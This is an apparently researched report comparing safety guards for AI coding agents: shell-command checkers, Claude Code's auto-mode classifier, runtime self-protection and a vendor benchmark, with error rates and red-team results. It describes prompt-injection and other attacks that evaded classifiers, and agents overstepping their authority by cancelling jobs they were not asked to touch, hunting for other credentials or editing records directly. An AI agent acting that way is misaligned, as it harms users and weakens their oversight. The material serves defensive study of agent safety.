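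Even perfect analysis of a command would not determine whether the guard should allow it. Liu and colleagues note that tools like ShellCheck flag problems with a script's quality, and that turning one into a guard would still require a policy on which effects to allow. Neither guard in this example can check whether the user wanted the file deleted.

### CARE's error rates, delay and effect on useful work

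Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands. Most of the dangerous ones came from Atomic Red Team, a library of simulated attacks for security testing, and RedCode-Exec, a set of attacks on coding agents. Nearly all the harmless ones came from NL2Bash, which pairs plain-English requests with shell commands. The tuning data and the test data shared no command templates. Liu and colleagues compared CARE with ten other configurations, one of which had no guard. The table shows some of these, including a rebuilt version of the OpenClaw guard that handles only shell commands.

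| Guard | False negative rate | False positive rate | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 22 patterns | 82.7% | 0.0% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw guard by Shan and colleagues, rebuilt | 42.7% | 0.3% | 0.02 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 32.7% | 11.3% | 45.9 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 17.7% | 45.9% | 17.3 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 24.1% | 1.8% | 0.34 ms |
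| CARE | 24.1% | 0.9% | 2.32 ms |

CARE has the best balance of errors in this test, but it still missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. It detected 92.1% of those that targeted credentials but only 62.5% of those that reached outside the workspace, a kind of attack the OpenClaw guard also handled poorly.

CARE's lexicon and path checks contribute more to detection than its attack patterns. The detection rate fell from 75.9% to 42.3% without the lexicon, to 52.7% without path checks, and to 60.9% without the patterns. Removing only the syntax tree made little difference, lowering the rate to 73.2%. A stricter warning threshold would have caught 96.8% of the dangerous commands but also blocked 23.1% of the harmless ones.

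CARE called its language model for only 23 of the 549 commands, whereas Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to evaluate every risky action. The model changed the outcome for three commands, all harmless file transfers between servers. This halved the false positive rate, but the improvement is not statistically significant because there were so few cases. Calling the model takes time, and the slowest 1% of decisions took about 51 milliseconds or more.

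CARE's low false positive rate let agents keep working. On 300 everyday shell tasks with up to five turns each, the agent completed 65.3% with CARE, the same as with no guard. When a language model judged every command instead, the agent completed 57.7% after 176 wrongful denials, compared with four under CARE.

However, CARE blocked far more harmless commands in three further samples, where its false positive rate was between 8.1% and 13.0%. This was partly because some of the harmless commands had been chosen for their resemblance to dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues estimate that if 100 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76 of them and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. At the false positive rates in the three samples, it would wrongly block roughly 800 to 1,300. CARE also did worse overall than the list of 22 patterns on a set that drew its dangerous commands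 from published exploit code, because such code tends to repeat a few stereotyped commands.

CARE's language model made it weaker against attacks written by a language model. Liu and colleagues had an agent produce 600 commands in response to harmful requests, then ran them in an isolated container. With no guard, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE's fixed checks alone reduced this to 37.3%, but the full system reduced it only to 52.5% because its model approved many commands that the fixed checks had flagged. The same model wrote the attacks and judged them, which may have led it to approve more of them. Until someone repeats the test with a different judge, the version without a model looks safer where attacks are the main concern.

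### How AgentTrust handles disguised commands and sequences

The same command can be written in many ways, and a text pattern catches only those its author anticipated. Of 250 disguised commands, the list of 22 patterns caught 39.2% and CARE caught 90.8%.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) handles disguised commands in a similar way, but it produces several plain versions of each command and checks them and the original against 170 rules. It applies the most severe result, so an extra version can reveal a danger but can't hide one. Unlike CARE, AgentTrust doesn't build a syntax tree, because Yang was concerned about the added complexity and the temptation to run parts of a command to understand them.

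Yang tested AgentTrust on 630 scenarios, 344 of which it should have blocked. It missed 6.4% of those, compared with 85.2% for a list of 50 patterns. When Yang turned off the step that handles disguised commands, the miss rate rose to 15.7%, or from about 22 missed actions to 54. On a separate set of 300 scenarios, which contains few disguised commands, turning off the step made no difference.

These miss rates are probably too low. When a scenario in the larger set revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang acknowledges that the result therefore doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks. Yang also wrote the labels for the smaller set, and no one else checked them.

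AgentTrust can also consult a language model, but only to make a verdict more severe, whereas CARE's model can approve commands that the fixed checks would have blocked. On the 630 scenarios, adding the model cut AgentTrust's miss rate from 6.4% to 0.3% and raised its false positive rate from 2.1% to 4.8%. Yang recommends using the model with the rules where a missed attack would do much more harm than an unnecessary refusal, and the rules alone for everyday programming.

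CARE and the OpenClaw guard check each command separately, so neither can detect an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps. AgentTrust keeps a history of the session and compares it with seven ordered sequences of steps, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it out. When enough steps of a sequence have occurred in order, it raises the risk level of the current action.

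Yang found that turning this feature off changed neither accuracy nor the miss rate and saved about 1.6 milliseconds per action. But the test cleared the history between scenarios, so no sequence could form. To test whether the feature works, Yang proposes a benchmark of about 50 attack chains, each with three to five steps that are harmless on their own.

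## Claude Code auto mode: a model that approves or blocks each action

Unlike CARE, Claude Code's auto mode takes the user's request into account. It gives the request and the agent's proposed action to a second language model, the classifier, which replaces the person who would otherwise approve each step. The classifier judges whether the action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorized it.

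Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plan customers. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked Anthropic's documentation on November 12, 2026, and reports that new interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or organization has chosen another default. Scripted runs and sessions under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most actions.

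### Approval fatigue

Anthropic built auto mode because users approve nearly all permission prompts. It put the approval rate at 93% in March and 97% in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste unrelated to safety.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered every command that starts with `python` or `node`, which in effect allows any program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. So for many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is very little review.

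### From a tool call to a decision

Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed series of steps, and the first one that applies decides the outcome. It starts with the user's permission rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule usually lets the call run without the classifier. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

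Auto mode keeps narrow allow rules, so if a rule allows `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, that command still bypasses the classifier, whatever the test scripts do. Anthropic offers a setting that prevents most of these bypasses by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier, but it delays each one.

If no rule applies, auto mode approves read-only actions and file edits inside the project without checking them. Anthropic reasons that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier and that users can review the edits later through version control. Edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own configuration, are an exception.

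Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. An action that clears this stage runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the same model receives the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Auto mode therefore uses reasoning only for the minority of actions that the first stage flags.

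The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language and divided into hard and soft blocks. Hard blocks, such as the one on sending code or secrets to outsiders, apply no matter what the user asked for. Soft blocks cover destructive actions such as a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. A listed exception or a user's request for that exact action can lift a soft block. According to Anthropic, a request to clean up a repository doesn't authorize a force push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

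Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push anything. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block actions that would break it, but the limit exists only in the transcript. It can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Suppose a user says "cancel my job," and the agent finds the job with the closest name on a computing cluster and issues a command to cancel it. The command reaches the classifier because it matches no permission rule and isn't a file edit. The user never named that job, and it may belong to someone else. Anthropic adapted this case from its incident log as an example of what auto mode should block. Another example is an agent that hits an authentication error and starts searching for other credentials, which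 is close to what happened at PocketOS.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file, and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier.

The agent's explanations could mislead the classifier. For example, an agent about to delete a branch might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and a classifier given that explanation might allow it. Tool results are a risk because they can contain injected instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent follows it, the classifier receives only the attempt to send them, which it can block without the file's contents.

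Anthropic tested other inputs to the classifier. Including the explanations and results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't tell whether the agent got a job number from a query or made it up, or who owns the job. The same problem arises with deletions like `rm -rf "$TARGET"`, where the variable's value may come from the output of an earlier command. Since version 2.1.205, a default rule blocks such a deletion if the classifier can't find where the variable got its value. The agent can then try again with the full path written out, which the classifier can judge.

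Anthropic has also begun to supply selected facts through the harness, so that the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. Claude Code also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

### Warnings about incoming content, and repeated denials

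Claude Code keeps tool results from the classifier, but the agent still has to read them. A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans each result before the agent reads it. If a result appears to contain an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning and passes the result along. To succeed, an injection has to evade the probe or work despite the warning, and then get the agent to take an action that the classifier accepts.

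When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the instructions look to the second agent as if a user had written them. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handoff and the second agent's full record of actions when the work comes back.

After three denials in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. This limits how many variations a compromised agent can try before a person notices.

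Claude Code has no user to ask during an unattended run, so at launch it ended any such run that reached the limit. Under the current rules in Anthropic's documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Long jobs no longer end over a few false positives, but nothing stops the agent from making further attempts.

### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions in March 2026. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused at the time or that someone had flagged afterward. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated.

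| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false positives but can't catch anything the first stage let through. Here it cut the number of wrongly blocked calls from roughly 850 to 40, but it also released about a tenth of the overeager actions and 39 of the leaks.

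The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The measured rate may also be too low, because Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and the set includes only actions that someone noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

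### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Consent is especially hard to judge when a request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others only hinted that something needed attention. For every request, an answer key listed what the agent could change and which similar items it had to leave alone.

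Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions, or 81.0%. Only 64% of them reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of those, so by the formula in the first section auto mode stopped 19% overall. The 36% that never reached the classifier were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode approves without a check. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files in the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those records directly. This gap matters most in projects where editing a file changes a live system, as it can with infrastructure configuration.

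The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the authorized actions it checked. On job cancellation, which Anthropic uses as an example, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 unauthorized actions. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests in November on newer software. They tested auto mode and the equivalent features in Qwen Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike auto mode's model, the model in the Codex feature, Auto-review, receives shortened tool results and can run read-only queries. It also decides differently, using ratings of how clearly the user authorized an action and how much harm the action could do.

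Auto mode approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's Auto-review 93% and Qwen Code's checker 80%. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each one judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent attempted only 24 out-of-scope actions, while Codex's attempted 84. None of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. Auto mode blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones.

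Yang and colleagues trace most of these errors to missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule that the action broke. Without the rule, a guard could only have guessed or blocked whatever it was unsure of. They then added one sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and software component, and had the guards judge the recorded actions again.

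| Guard | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex Auto-review | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting rates differ slightly from the ones above because the models' decisions vary from run to run. The added sentence also helped the agents. They repeated all the tasks with it, a total of 384 runs, and proposed no out-of-scope actions.

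A stronger checking model helped much less. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, auto mode's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused every second-stage request and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

The sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Users would have to write their own and would sometimes forget a restriction or get one wrong. Still, telling the agent whose files it may touch takes little effort, and on this evidence it helps more than any change to the classifier.

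These tests also bear on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results. Yang and colleagues compared different inputs across ten model settings. Adding tool results didn't reduce misses overall under the original requests, but it cut them from 9% to 2% once the requests stated the scope. Misses fell most, from 60% to 4%, when the agent canceled a job by its number, since the job's owner may appear only in the output of an earlier query. But the study didn't put injected text in the tool results, which is the danger Anthropic wants to avoid, so it can't show whether including them would be worth the risk.

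Auto-review already has this information but makes a different kind of error. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It rated 46 of these as high-risk and blocked them all. It rated the other 30 as medium-risk and approved 16 of them, nearly always citing their small or reversible effects. A user who has said not to touch a colleague's files probably doesn't expect the guard to allow it when the damage is minor.

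### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Anthropic argued in August that a classifier should be compared with how people respond to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

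The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same set (89%). The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

These testers' refusal rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as would be expected from approval fatigue. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting a company's systems. But that doesn't easily explain the drop, since the stakes were the same throughout.

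The 89% figure is harder to apply to real work. A command swapped in from outside has no connection to the user's task, so a classifier that compares actions with requests should detect it more easily than an overeager action.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

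This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If they do, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions in each mode.

The same problem affects Anthropic's productivity figure. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been more active before they adopted it.

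### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behavior and honest mistakes, so attacks need separate tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more context about the code repository and the rules for handling data.

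Apollo then repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks directly. If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes would have brought it to just under 8%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples.

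Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per configuration. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it left out of the comparison.

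| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Recent Claude models without a guard | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without a guard | 19.03% |

The zero is mostly evidence about the Claude models, which resisted almost every attack without a guard and left auto mode little to stop. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds, so the test is better evidence that Auto-review works than that auto mode does. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

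Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had gotten Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode. Rehberger put the success rate at 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to shut the malicious program down, but auto mode blocked the shutdown command. These false positives prolonged the attack, which is more serious than the delay false positives usually cause.

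Rehberger's result is compatible with Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks. Running each scenario ten times shows how reliably Claude resists those 72 attacks, but little about how it would handle others. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes on 72 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Aegis's perfect score on 48 attacks has the same limitation. Rehberger was also looking specifically for an attack that worked against this product, and one is all an attacker needs.

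The attack also wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never follows a planted instruction, a point Willison later added after a reader raised it. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says the attack succeeded because each step was reasonable individually and the classifier evaluates one action at a time. This is only partly right, since the classifier does receive the agent's earlier commands. But it doesn't receive their output, so it may have no information about a program that came from somewhere else.

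The classifier can miss a command's hidden effects even when no attacker is involved. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also overwrote source code, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The study's own guard first runs a command in a sandbox, then gives the approving model a report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The sandbox adds about half a second to each command the guard allows.

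### Whether auto mode is enough without a sandbox

Anthropic writes that auto mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers. In its March account, the company called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully. According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a security flaw, reasoning that the classifier is a best-effort convenience and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with network access controls.

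Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one command after another. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wants independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. After Rehberger's attack, he and Rehberger both recommended running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or other sandbox, with restricted network access and no accessible credentials.

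The case for this is that a sandbox can stop an attack without recognizing it. If the agent can't read a credential, no sequence of reasonable-looking steps will leak it. But a sandbox can't judge how an agent uses access it legitimately has, so it doesn't replace the classifier. The two also work together in Claude Code, where the classifier reviews requests from sandboxed commands to reach new network addresses.

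So the disagreement is mainly about what users should have by default. Anthropic does not list isolation as a requirement for hands-off work in auto mode and describes a sandbox as an additional layer of defense. That is reasonable for someone working on their own code with little to lose. It is much harder to defend for an agent that runs overnight, reads material from strangers and can reach a company's credentials, because failing to block a single harmful action may be enough to cause serious damage.

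## Runtime application self-protection for agents, and the OASB product scorecard

Once auto mode approves a command, it has no control over what the resulting program does. The deployment tool overwrote source code after the classifier had let it run. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) runs its checks inside the program, when the program opens a file, starts a process or queries a database.

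### RASP in web applications

*Application Layer Intrusion Detection with Combination of Explicit-Rule-Based and Machine Learning Algorithms* (2014) credits the research firm Gartner with introducing the concept of RASP. Early products from HP and Prevoty focused on SQL injection and cross-site scripting, both on the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) list of leading web risks.

The RASP component in *Deriving Static Security Testing from Runtime Security Protection for Web Applications* (2021) hooks a program's operations by adding a monitor to its source code. Other products attach hooks to the software that runs the program, without changing the program's source code.

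The standard example is SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname. The developer wrote a database query with a gap for the name:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '[input]'`

If a customer enters `Smith`, the database looks for Smith. If an attacker enters `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the query:

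`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

The second condition is always true, so the database would return every customer's orders. A RASP hook on the database call receives the finished query and, because it runs inside the application, also has the web request that led to it. The hook can parse the query and find where the customer's input ended up. `Smith` fills a single value, as the developer intended, while the attacker's input adds an operator and a new comparison. Because this changes the query's structure, the hook blocks the call before the query reaches the database.

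A web application firewall sits in front of the application and can inspect only the traffic. It can search a request for text that resembles SQL, but it has no information about what the application will do with that text. Someone asking about SQL injection on a programming forum might send the same characters as an attacker, and the forum would store them harmlessly as one value. A firewall that matches the text would block the post, but RASP would not. RASP also avoids the mistake Aegis made with legitimate queries containing "OR", because an "OR" that the developer wrote is part of the expected structure.

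Li, Li and Lin (2023), in *Low-level RASP*, compare the information different defenses have during an attack in which a web request makes a Java program contact a hostile server. The firewall has the text of the request. A monitor on the host machine records that the application's process opened a network connection. RASP has both, plus the Java method that ran in between.

Some systems compare a query with the application's past behavior instead of the current request. SQLBlock, the system in *You shall not pass* (2020), builds a profile from unit tests or harmless traffic, and a plugin in the database blocks queries that don't fit it. SQLBlock doesn't need to analyze the user's input, but a feature that wasn't used while the profile was being built could stop working.

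RASP is also a US government security control. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which also contains the reference monitor control, lists it in Revision 5 as SI-7(17). The control's text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-7(17) Runtime Application Self-Protection*, requires an organization to implement self-protection at runtime but lets it choose the specific controls, so even a weak product can meet the requirement.

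### What RASP costs and what it misses

RASP needs different hooks for each programming language. Li and colleagues say that most security teams can't accept the cost of building, deploying and maintaining a separate version for every language their company uses. They moved the common parts into a shared engine that works beneath the language, so each of the five languages they tried needed fewer than 300 lines of new code. They report that the system ran for a year without a failure.

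The checks also delay the program, because an operation must wait for its hook to finish. A narrow check can be fast. SQLBlock, for example, added less than 0.31 milliseconds per query. But RASP often needs a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an operation), and Li and colleagues found that collecting one in Java is slow.

A more basic problem is that the guard runs inside the program it protects, so a fault in the guard can crash the program, and the guard stops when the program does. Li and colleagues also warn that an attacker who gets code running inside the process may be able to disable the guard or avoid its hooks. RASP therefore has trouble meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that security research usually examines an agent's inputs and outputs and assumes that the code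 in between is correct, an assumption that a guard inside the harness depends on.

RASP also misses attacks on web applications, where it has had years to mature. One difficult class exploits deserialization, which turns stored or transmitted data back into program objects. A malicious object can make the program run an attacker's commands. In *JANUS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against such attacks on 16 vulnerable installations of six applications. Between 18.8% and 55.0% of held-out attacks succeeded against the existing defenses, which included a firewall and two RASP products, Datadog RASP and OpenRASP. Their own system, Janus, combines restrictions at the gateway, in the application and in the operating system. It reduced attack success to 6.2%, and 98.4% of the tests of normal features still passed. Each layer has only part of the information. For example, a filter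 in the application can reject certain kinds of object but may still permit a harmful use of an allowed kind.

### Why agents need a different test of legitimacy

Developers can hook a harness's file, process and network operations as they would in a web application, but they can't use the same test to decide which operations are legitimate.

In the shop example, the developer wrote the structure of the query in advance and customers supply only values, so input that becomes code is a strong sign of an attack. An agent, however, normally turns text into commands. A user who types "delete the old build files" wants a deletion command, and an instruction planted in a web page becomes a command in the same way. The hook may receive an identical command in both cases, and it has no developer's template to compare it with.

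The original test still works in some tool servers. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for looking up orders, and the model supplies only the surname. RASP in the tool server can block a surname that changes the query's structure, no matter whose instructions led the model to send it. But if the tool accepts a complete SQL query from the model, any structure could be legitimate.

In other cases, the guard needs a different standard for judging a call. Progent compares the call with rules written for the task, and auto mode compares it with the user's request. A RASP system for agents can use a list of hosts, folders and tools the operator approved in advance, or a record of the agent's normal behavior. Neither changes with the user's request, so an overeager agent can do a lot of damage while staying within the approved list or its normal behavior.

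*A2AS* (2025) uses the term "self-defense" differently, to mean adding security instructions to the model's context that tell the model to treat outside content as untrusted. These instructions are in effect prompt rules rather than a guard.

### ARP: which parts block and which only report

OpenA2A, which publishes open-source security tools for agents, adapted RASP for agents in its Agent Runtime Protection (ARP). ARP works with agents that run on Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript outside a browser. It combines hooks inside the program, monitors outside the program that watch the operating system, and checks on the text that agents exchange with models and tools.

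| Component | What it checks | When it checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, network and file monitors | Running programs, open connections, and changes to watched files | After the event | Report it; a rule can then pause or kill a process |
| Hooks in Node.js | New processes, outbound connections, and file operations | Before the operation | Report it; a rule can pause or kill a process |
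| Message checks called from code | Prompts, model output, tool calls, and messages between agents | When the developer's code calls them | Return a result for that code to act on |
| Proxy | The same kinds of messages in transit | As they pass through | Logs threats and forwards the messages by default |

The monitors can't prevent the event that triggers them, and they may miss it. The process and network monitors only take snapshots, although OpenA2A describes the monitors as catching "everything on the system". In its sample configuration, ARP lists running processes every five seconds and open connections every ten. A command that runs for one second has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in a snapshot, and a half-second connection has about a one-in-20 chance. The file monitor relies on a Node.js feature that reports changes to files but not reads, so it can't be expected to notice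 an agent reading a password file.

The hooks are the part of ARP most like traditional RASP. They run before the operation and take less than a millisecond. But OpenA2A lists only four responses: log the event, send an alert, pause the process, or kill it. None of these does what Progent does, which is to block one operation and let the agent try something else. Under the sample rules, a high-severity violation just produces an alert, and a critical threat leads to a kill only if a language model confirms it.

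Like other RASP hooks, these cover only their own process. If an agent runs a Python script, the process hook receives the command that starts it. After that, only the monitors can detect what the script does. Checks in the kernel, like those in AgentBouncer, can cover the script too.

If ARP had been running inside PocketOS's harness, its process hook would have received the command-line request that deleted the database. If the agent used `curl`, a common program for such requests, ARP would have flagged it, because `curl` is on its list of suspicious programs. The list also includes `python` and `ssh`, which coding agents use all the time, so an agent that was killed at every match would get little work done. Only logging the matches would have recorded the deletion without preventing it.

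The message checks compare text with about 20 patterns for threats such as prompt injection, leaked API keys and tool arguments that reach outside a permitted folder. They can also flag a tool or another agent that isn't on an approved list. These comparisons take about 10 microseconds.

When ARP's rules flag an event, a statistical check measures how far the behavior is from the agent's average. ARP can then send the remaining unclear cases to a language model, with a default budget of $5 a month. OpenA2A says on the package page for *arp-guard*, the current version of ARP, that rules and statistics settle 99% of events. This keeps costs down, but it isn't evidence that ARP settled those events correctly. There is also little outside experience with ARP. The page shows four downloads a week, although OpenA2A also distributes ARP as part of a larger tool, HackMyAgent.

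### How OASB tests a product

The main evidence for ARP comes from a benchmark by the same project, OpenA2A. The Open Agent Security Benchmark (*OASB*) tests security products rather than agents. OpenA2A released it in February 2026 with 182 scenarios and added 40 more ten days later, for a total of 222. It maps them to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and to the ten leading risks for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

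| What the scenarios test | Number |
|---|---|
| Detecting process, network and file events | 73 |
| Checking prompts, tool calls and messages between agents | 40 |
| Detecting attacks with several steps | 33 |
| Detecting or intercepting real operations on a computer | 28 |
| Rules, anomaly scores and use of a language model | 21 |
| Logging, alerting, pausing and killing | 18 |
| Normal behavior, including false positives | 13 |

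These counts, which combine some of OpenA2A's categories, add up to 226 rather than 222. OpenA2A doesn't explain the difference.

To connect a product, a developer writes an adapter, which is code that translates between the product and the benchmark. In a typical scenario, OASB uses the adapter to inject an event, such as a description of a connection to a host often used for stealing data. It then waits a set time for the product to report a matching event with the right classification and severity. An alert counts as a detection even if the product would have let the connection go ahead. Other scenarios test the response, for example by checking that the product can kill a process.

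OASB calculates a detection rate, a false positive rate, and the delay that 95% of responses stay within from the results. The detection rate is a form of technique coverage that counts attack scenarios, and OASB also breaks it down by technique.

OpenA2A reports that ARP passes all 222 scenarios and has 100% detection coverage. Yet the same documentation lists four gaps in what ARP detects and names the scenario that covers each one. For example, one scenario requires the product to detect a burst of connections, but ARP tracks hosts, not the rate of connections. Another tests whether the product can connect process, network and file events from a single attack, which ARP can't do. If ARP passes these scenarios, a pass can't always mean that it detected the attack. The tests may be written to confirm ARP's documented behavior, including its gaps. That would be a sensible way to test software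 for unwanted changes, but 100% would then be the wrong figure to publish as detection coverage.

### The conflict of interest

OpenA2A wrote the product, the benchmark, the adapter that connects them, and the deliberately vulnerable agents that some scenarios can use as targets. It added the 40 scenarios on prompts and messages to go with the version of ARP that introduced checks on them. Five of those scenarios test whether ARP's own patterns match known examples without false alarms. Like Aegis's suite of 48 attacks, these five mostly check for bugs.

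The benchmark's design favors ARP, intentionally or not. The 21 scenarios on rules, anomaly scores and language models follow ARP's three layers of analysis, and the 18 on responses follow its sequence of logging, alerting, pausing and killing. Progent has no anomaly score and never needs to pause a process, so it would lose points on scenarios that don't measure how well it stops attacks.

To OpenA2A's credit, the code is open, anyone can run the scenarios on another product, and the list of gaps is public. It has also published less flattering results. In April, OpenA2A (2026) added a separate test of HackMyAgent's scanner, which looks for malicious skills, the add-ons that give agents new abilities. The test has 4,245 labeled samples, of which 270 are malicious. Text patterns alone found 51.1% of the malicious samples. The full scanner found all of them but wrongly flagged 3.2% of the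 harmless ones, so almost a third of its warnings were false. Scanning a skill before use is a different task from guarding a running agent, so these figures can't replace ARP's score, but they show how much a pattern-based tool can miss when the test contains a broader range of examples.

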